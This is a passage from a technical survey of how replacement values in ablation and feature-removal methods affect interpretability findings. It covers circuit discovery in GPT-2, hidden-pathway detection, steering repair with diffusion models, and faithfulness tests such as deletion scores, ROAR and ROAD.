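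If a random replacement doesn't depend on the input, its average loss is the average of the losses from the constants it could take, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. The best constant deletes just as much information, so any loss above this minimum comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured the excess by ablating attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time in GPT-2 small while it completed sentences like the one about Mary and John.

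| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information. Optimal ablation has, by definition, the lowest loss among the methods that do not use the input, but the definition does not guarantee a gap this large. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is separate evidence in its favour, though counterfactual values can also cause spoofing.

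The gap matters most when researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do a task alone. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, so the damage from hundreds of replacements adds up. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation.

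Some of that improvement may come from the constants themselves. They can carry information that all the sentences share, such as that the next word is a name, though not information about a particular sentence. A circuit could then seem sufficient because the constants supply this shared information. Optimal ablation can also produce unrealistic activity. In the example with four values, no constant does better than 2.5, which the component never outputs.

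The choice of replacement also affects where a fact seems to be stored. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers hide the words "Eiffel Tower" from the model, restore the original activity in a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. When random noise hid the subject, restoring five attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. When an optimized constant hid it, the peak rose to 42.6%, while the average for seemingly unimportant middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant makes the important layers stand out more, but the experiment can't show that it locates the facts more accurately, because nobody knows where the model stores them.

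### How far conclusions depend on the choice

Whether a circuit seems sufficient depends heavily on what replaces the activity of the components outside it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a circuit kept the model's prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything else and in 3% when resampled values did. Zeros make the circuit look better because they also remove components that make the model's answer less likely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) likewise reports that a test was much harder for circuits to pass with resampled values than with means.

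Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer counterfactual values in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, because a component actually produces them on some input. The table compares three versions of one fast search method that differ only in their ablation. The first three columns of scores measure how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The last column measures how well each version ranks the true connections above the others in a model trained to contain a known circuit, so higher is better.

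| Ablation used in the search | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual ablation does best in all three comparisons on ordinary models, but the benchmark also uses it to evaluate the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues say this result is to be expected. On the known circuit, where the score does not depend on an ablation, counterfactual ablation narrowly comes last of the three methods. Optimal ablation was also at a disadvantage, because the benchmark learned its constants separately from the circuit. Learning them together, as Li and Janson do, required too much computation.

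Comparisons between circuits can be much less sensitive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were not specific to their tasks. With one of the two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific, with a gap of 29.4 points.

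These results came from zero ablation. The conclusions held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation. The new drops in accuracy correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. Because they compare one circuit with another, any damage that zeros do to both equally cancels out.

Zero and mean ablation can also agree simply because they replace activity with nearly the same values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the two in five models whose average activity was close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activity was often further from zero. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is therefore weak evidence of what resampling would show.

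Small effects depend most on the choice of ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation.

Even with a better replacement, ablating components one at a time can also miss a component whose work another takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads, which become important only when other heads are off, in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753 depending on the replacement, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by ablating heads together scored at least 0.941 with all four replacements tested. The main problem was removing heads one at a time, as it is with two input features that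 duplicate each other.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Even a value that a component naturally produces can be unrealistic alongside the rest of the network's activity. Suppose the natural activity of two neurons fills a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that some such swap gives a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with its sides lined up with the neurons' axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved the activity of real models away from its natural distribution.

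Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two neurons, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may produce a pattern that never occurs naturally, but nothing later in the network changes. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or when it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

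In one example, a layer outputs four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network classifies an input as A if any of them is active. One unit is active only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens with real inputs.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The pattern (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose first two numbers add up to 1 and last two to 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because of the unit that never fires on real inputs.

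Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The edit shows that this change makes the network answer A, but not how the network recognizes A on its own.

### Detecting a right answer from the wrong mechanism

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose between "is" and "are", and the other was to choose between "he" and "she". The planted pathways are inactive on every test sentence but activate when an intervention pushes activity later in the network beyond its natural limits. An intervention has succeeded through the wrong mechanism if it produces the intended answer and that answer flips back when the researchers turn off the planted pathways.

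An obvious detector is the distance between the altered activity and the nearest natural example. Liu and Chen instead propose rerunning the model while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A second version first moves the later activity towards nearby natural examples.

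The table shows the range of scores across models and tasks. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural example | Forcing neurons into range | Moving towards natural examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives single neurons outside their range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
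| Keeps each neuron in range, but combines them unnaturally | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often did worse than guessing, probably because a small shift is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger shift.

The scores in the first row are high partly because those pathways create exactly what the test is designed to detect. The second row is harder because each value is ordinary and only the combination is unusual, like a height of 195 cm with a weight of 45 kg. On the pronoun task in the largest model, no detector was reliably better than chance.

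These results cast doubt on some checks already in use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags altered activity that is far from its natural average, then labels it harmless or pernicious by the size of its effect. Liu and Chen did not test that rule, but the same kind of distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in their experiments. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, checked that their interventions shifted the activity no more than natural inputs differ from each other. This rules out large disruption but not a hidden pathway. Their stronger evidence is that the same interventions had no effect when applied one word later.

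Training an intervention makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in a network's activity along which swapping activity between two inputs changes the answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways, which were easier for gradient descent to use than the model's own mechanism.

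In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. But when DAS was barred from using the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range, so nobody knows how common such cases are in ordinary models.

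### Moving activity back towards the normal range

A generative model can learn what natural activity looks like, much as an inpainter learns what photographs look like. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion lists of activity values from the middle layers of two Llama language models. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor.

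They use the result to repair steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activity to make the text more positive, say, or more scientific. Strong steering often produces garbled or repetitive text. The repair has three steps:

1. Add the steering direction to the activity $z$.
2. Mix the result with random noise $\epsilon$ in equal parts, $0.5z + 0.5\epsilon$.
3. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in 20 steps.

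At the same level of fluency, the repaired text showed more of the intended quality. However, the generated activity is still distinguishable from real activity. In the smaller Llama model, the distance between generated and real activity was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activity. In the larger model, the distances were 5.93 and 2.60.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activity that no prompt could. Requiring an exact match with some prompt's activity is a very strict standard, because prompts produce only isolated points, and steered activity can miss all of them and still be very close to one.

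The repair changes what the experiment tests. Noising and denoising unedited activity raised the larger model's prediction error by 0.05, so the repair is a small intervention too. It may also undo the edit. In the example by Grant and colleagues, the edited pattern (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) is equally far from both class-A patterns and from the class-B pattern it started as. Moving it to the nearest natural pattern could therefore make the network answer A through its usual units, or restore B. Grant and colleagues instead move it to the nearest mixture of the two class-A patterns, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no real input produces either, and the network no longer answers A.

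A similar repair after an ablation could restore what the researcher removed if the rest of the activity implies it, just as an inpainter can restore the hidden part of a freight car. Luo and colleagues test steering, not ablation, and they acknowledge that adding noise loses information that a model conditioned on the clean activity might keep. Their model also treats each word's activity separately, so it cannot correct inconsistencies between the activity of different words.

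*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids the repair by fitting a curved surface to the natural activity and moving along that surface. This makes the change easier to specify, but the result depends on how well the surface fits.

The failure of distance as a detector shows that realistic activity at the point of intervention doesn't guarantee normal activity in later layers. Liu and Chen got better results by penalizing unnatural activity in those later layers. Without the penalty, at least 98.5% of DAS's successes with pronouns in GPT-2 small relied mainly on visible planted pathways. The penalty cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining ones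 still came from the planted pathways.

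## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests show

Researchers can rarely check an attribution against the right answer, because nobody knows how much each pixel of a photograph matters to a trained network. Most tests instead remove the features that the attribution ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. But removing features for a test raises the same problem as removing them for an explanation, because something has to replace them.

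### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion test removes an input's features in order, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the model's output after each removal. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input with the top $k$ of its $d$ features removed, the score is the average output,

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A low score means the output fell quickly, which counts in favour of the explanation. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a high score is better. With images, researchers remove many pixels at each step to save time; Agarwal and Nguyen removed 1,792 at a time.

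Both scores depend only on the order of the features, not on the size of their attributions. In the earlier example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 90% of records and the model outputs $x_1$. On the input (1,1), the marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) and the conditional attributions are (0.3, 0.2). Both rank $x_1$ first, so no deletion test can distinguish them.

The result also depends on how the test removes a feature. The table shows the model's output on (1,1) for three ways of removing one feature.

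| Replacement value | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Drawn from all records | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drawn from records that match on the other feature | 0.9 | 1 |

All three tests correctly favour an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.1 as the replacement becomes more realistic. If the two features always agreed, the conditional test could not detect which one the model uses.

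A test can also favour explanations that remove features the same way it does, as Pham and colleagues found for text. Chang and colleagues filled the gaps with the same adversarial network that FIDO uses, and FIDO needed fewer replacements than Fong and Vedaldi's mask method, which uses blurring. Agarwal and Nguyen instead set pixels to zero, and the two methods almost tied, with deletion scores of 0.1638 for FIDO and 0.1654 for the mask method on ImageNet, and 0.1987 and 0.2014 on Places365. The two tests used different images, so the fill may not be the only reason the results differ.

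A method doesn't always score better when it removes pixels the same way the test does, though. Agarwal and Nguyen's test should have favoured the ordinary versions of LIME and the sliding patch, which grey out pixels, yet both did better with the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen also used the saliency metric, which needs no fill because it crops and enlarges the highlighted region. On this metric, the inpainter improved the sliding patch and the redesigned mask method but made little difference to LIME.

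*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out a further problem with deletion. It both removes information and produces unfamiliar images, and either can lower the output, so the score mixes the two effects.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that unfamiliar images can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

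Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network after each removal:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares. The faster accuracy falls, the better the explanation method.

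Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of gradient methods on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients with a black baseline and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative signals as it traces the gradient back) all did worse than a random ranking, though all three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image did not help, but averaging the squared scores or taking their variance worked far better than a random ranking.

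*GANMEX* (2020) uses an adversarial network to generate a baseline image of another class. Its attributions did better on ROAR than those based on a zero baseline or expected gradients.

ROAR's weakness is that it measures the accuracy of new networks, which may use different features from the network being explained. Suppose the true label in the two-feature example is $x_1$. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model can use $x_2$ and still be right 90% of the time. If the features always agreed, removing either one alone would not affect accuracy. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining features contain, which is closer to faithfulness to the model's behaviour on the data than to faithfulness to the function.

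An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present as support for ROAR shows the same problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those features were important, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative ones. They conclude that only ROAR could detect that the ranking was bad.

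But all 16 features also contained the same random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to work out the size of the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, much as the diabetes predictor subtracted the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading. Removing those 12 features broke this calculation, which the original model relied on. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that this model used them, even though the label can be predicted without them, as ROAR showed.

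### Smooth maps have an advantage

ROAR also tends to give better scores to maps that highlight solid patches than to maps that highlight scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels reveal roughly what a single missing pixel contained but much less about the middle of a large missing patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful kinds of averaging tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

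*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested whether the shape of a method's maps affects its ROAR results. One of the paper's methods did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, but smoothing its maps made its results similar to theirs. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so at least part of the original gap came from the shape of the maps.

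*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR alone. It recommends also reporting each map's total variation, which measures how much the scores differ between neighbouring pixels.

### When the gap gives away the answer

Retraining creates another problem, known as label leakage. Suppose a network classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good explanation highlights the object. ROAR covers the object with a plain colour and trains a new network. That network can predict the side from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

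If the test instead keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, leakage can make a useless explanation look perfect. An explanation method could use the network's answer to remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network could then tell the classes apart by where pixels are missing, even though the explanation doesn't show which pixels the original network used.

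Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express the problem with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after the gaps have been filled. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

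The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can extract from the filled image. The first term on the right is the information from the pixels' values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. Filling with a plain colour makes the mask easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

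To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks. With one explanation method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the complete photographs. Leakage may also help explain why some methods did worse than a random ranking on ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

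The fill can leak the label as well. Suppose a test keeps only the word "the" from a positive review and has a language model complete the text without changing its label. The classifier will probably classify the result as positive, so "the" will seem sufficient for the prediction. LIME-LLM's neutral infills follow this kind of instruction, so they would be poorly suited to testing whether a few words are sufficient. An infill generated from the remaining words alone avoids this problem, because any information it contains about the label comes from those words.

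### Fills that hide the mask

Rong and colleagues reduce leakage by making the filled pixels hard to recognize. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all of them together. They also add a little random noise to make the averages harder to detect. Averaging works because neighbouring pixels are similar, with a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side in CIFAR-10.

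The table shows how much the fill affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 after replacing the half of the pixels that one explanation method scores highest.

| Fill | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Average of neighbours, with noise | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| Generative adversarial network | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The same explanation of the same network looks excellent when masked pixels are filled with the average colour and poor when an adversarial network fills them. Retraining removes most of the difference. The average colour then gives the highest accuracy even though it adds no picture content, as would be expected if it reveals the mask's shape.

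With the neighbour fill, retraining also changes the ranking of explanation methods much less. Rong and colleagues therefore propose ROAD (remove and debias), a test that uses this fill and skips retraining. They ranked eight explanation methods in several ways and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour fill |
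|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, highest-scoring pixels removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, lowest-scoring pixels removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. However, on a collection of larger food photographs, the new fill improved the agreement between the two removal orders with retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining, which is how ROAD works.

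Agreement between rankings doesn't show that they are correct, because different versions of a test can share a bias. ROAD's neighbour fill restores scattered pixels almost perfectly but large patches badly, so the test probably also favours smooth maps.

The adversarial network hid the mask better than the neighbour fill, but Rong and colleagues decided against it. It took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added features that weren't in the original image, such as new markings on a dog. With 90% of the pixels missing, it produced artefacts that could distort the test.

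### Making the fill matter less

Blücher and colleagues, who compared diffusion infill with simpler fills, run each test twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. They score the explanation by the gap between the two curves of model output. Suppose the average output is 0.3 in the first order and 0.7 in the second. If a harsher fill lowers both by 0.2, to 0.1 and 0.5, the gap is still 0.4. Real fills don't lower both curves equally, but the combined score ranked explanation methods much more consistently across fills than either order alone.

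In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal instead train the model on texts with missing words, so that it is familiar with gaps. If the missing words are chosen at random, the gaps contain no information about the label, so using them would not help the model predict it. This method also requires only one training run, while ROAR requires new networks for every explanation method and every share of removed pixels.

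With enough data, the best output of a model trained on masked inputs is the probability of the label given the remaining words. This is also the conditional value function of a perfect classifier, so training on masked inputs is another way to get conditional values, one that doesn't need a generative model. But the developer has to do it before deployment, because retraining an existing classifier this way produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

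### What the squared error can't decide

Frye and colleagues designed $\mathrm{MSE}_v$, their squared-error score for tabular data, to be lowest for the true conditional expectation. It is therefore a fair way to compare estimates of conditional values, but not to compare conditional values with marginal ones.

For the model that outputs $x_1$, for example, both value functions equal the output when $x_1$ is known, so the error is zero. When only $x_2$ is known, the marginal version always gives 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The conditional version gives 0.9 or 0.1, with an average squared error of 0.09. Averaged over the two coalitions, the error is 0.125 for the marginal version and 0.045 for the conditional version.

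We could just as well define a score that favours marginal values, by comparing $v(S)$ with the model's output after replacing the removed features with values from a random record.

| Output to predict | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| On the real record, as in $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| On a record with random replacements | 0.125 | 0.205 |

Both value functions are exact here, so neither score reflects estimation error. The scores compare how well the explanations predict the model's behaviour on real records and the effect of editing the input, respectively.

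Olsen and Christensen use $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ appropriately, because they state that they consider only conditional Shapley values. The poor scores of marginal sampling in their comparison don't mean that marginal values describe the model badly.

### Do the explanations help people?

All these tests measure what happens to a model. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) also studied people who use the explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in what replaces the removed features. They explained logistic regressions and boosted trees trained on five datasets, including credit applications, maternal health and card fraud. As in FastSHAP, a neural network produced the scores for every version.

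The study's 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They did not know which version they were seeing.

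| Source of the removed features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
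| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered records with a different prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The last three columns are odds ratios. The accuracy and confidence columns compare each explanation with no explanation, so 1 means no effect, while the clarity column compares it with the average explanation. Conditional values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%. If people were highly confident in half of the cases without an explanation, they would be highly confident in about 61% with conditional values.

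No version reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people trust a system more without making better decisions. However, the estimate for conditional values is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. For people who are right 70% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to an accuracy between 61% and 77% with one.

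The conditional version was also only an approximation, because it filled in missing features by sampling from a background set of 100 records, giving more weight to those closest to the case. The neural network had trouble reproducing these scores. Its top feature matched the one from a slower, more precise calculation in 63% of cases, compared with 80% for the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out generative versions as too slow for systems that must respond within milliseconds, so the study can't show whether better conditional sampling would have helped.

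Conditional and marginal values tied at 0.16 on the deletion test, but that is weak evidence that they are equally faithful. The score measures how quickly the model's predictions become uncertain as features are removed, and the paper doesn't say how the test removes them. If it sets them to zero, that would help explain why the zero baseline scored best, even though people rated it the most confusing.

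More generally, good scores on the automatic tests were not associated with higher confidence or clarity. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The automatic tests can still be useful, because an explanation can describe a model correctly without helping someone who has already seen the model's risk score.

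### Which tests favour conditional and generative methods

Conditional values do best on tests that measure how well partial information predicts the model's output on real data. $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ guarantees this result. Tests in which the model behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs, such as the outlier experiment, also favour them. ROAR tends to favour them too because it measures the information left in the data, but leakage and the advantage of smooth maps make its results hard to interpret.

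Marginal values do best on tests that edit inputs without regard to the other features, or that require a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. The LendingClub test is an example.

When an explanation method uses a generator to fill in removed parts of an image, a deletion test with the same generator gives the most favourable results but is the least informative. Tests that remove pixels differently, or remove none, provide better evidence. On these tests, Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainting versions of existing methods usually beat the originals, though the gains in localisation were small.
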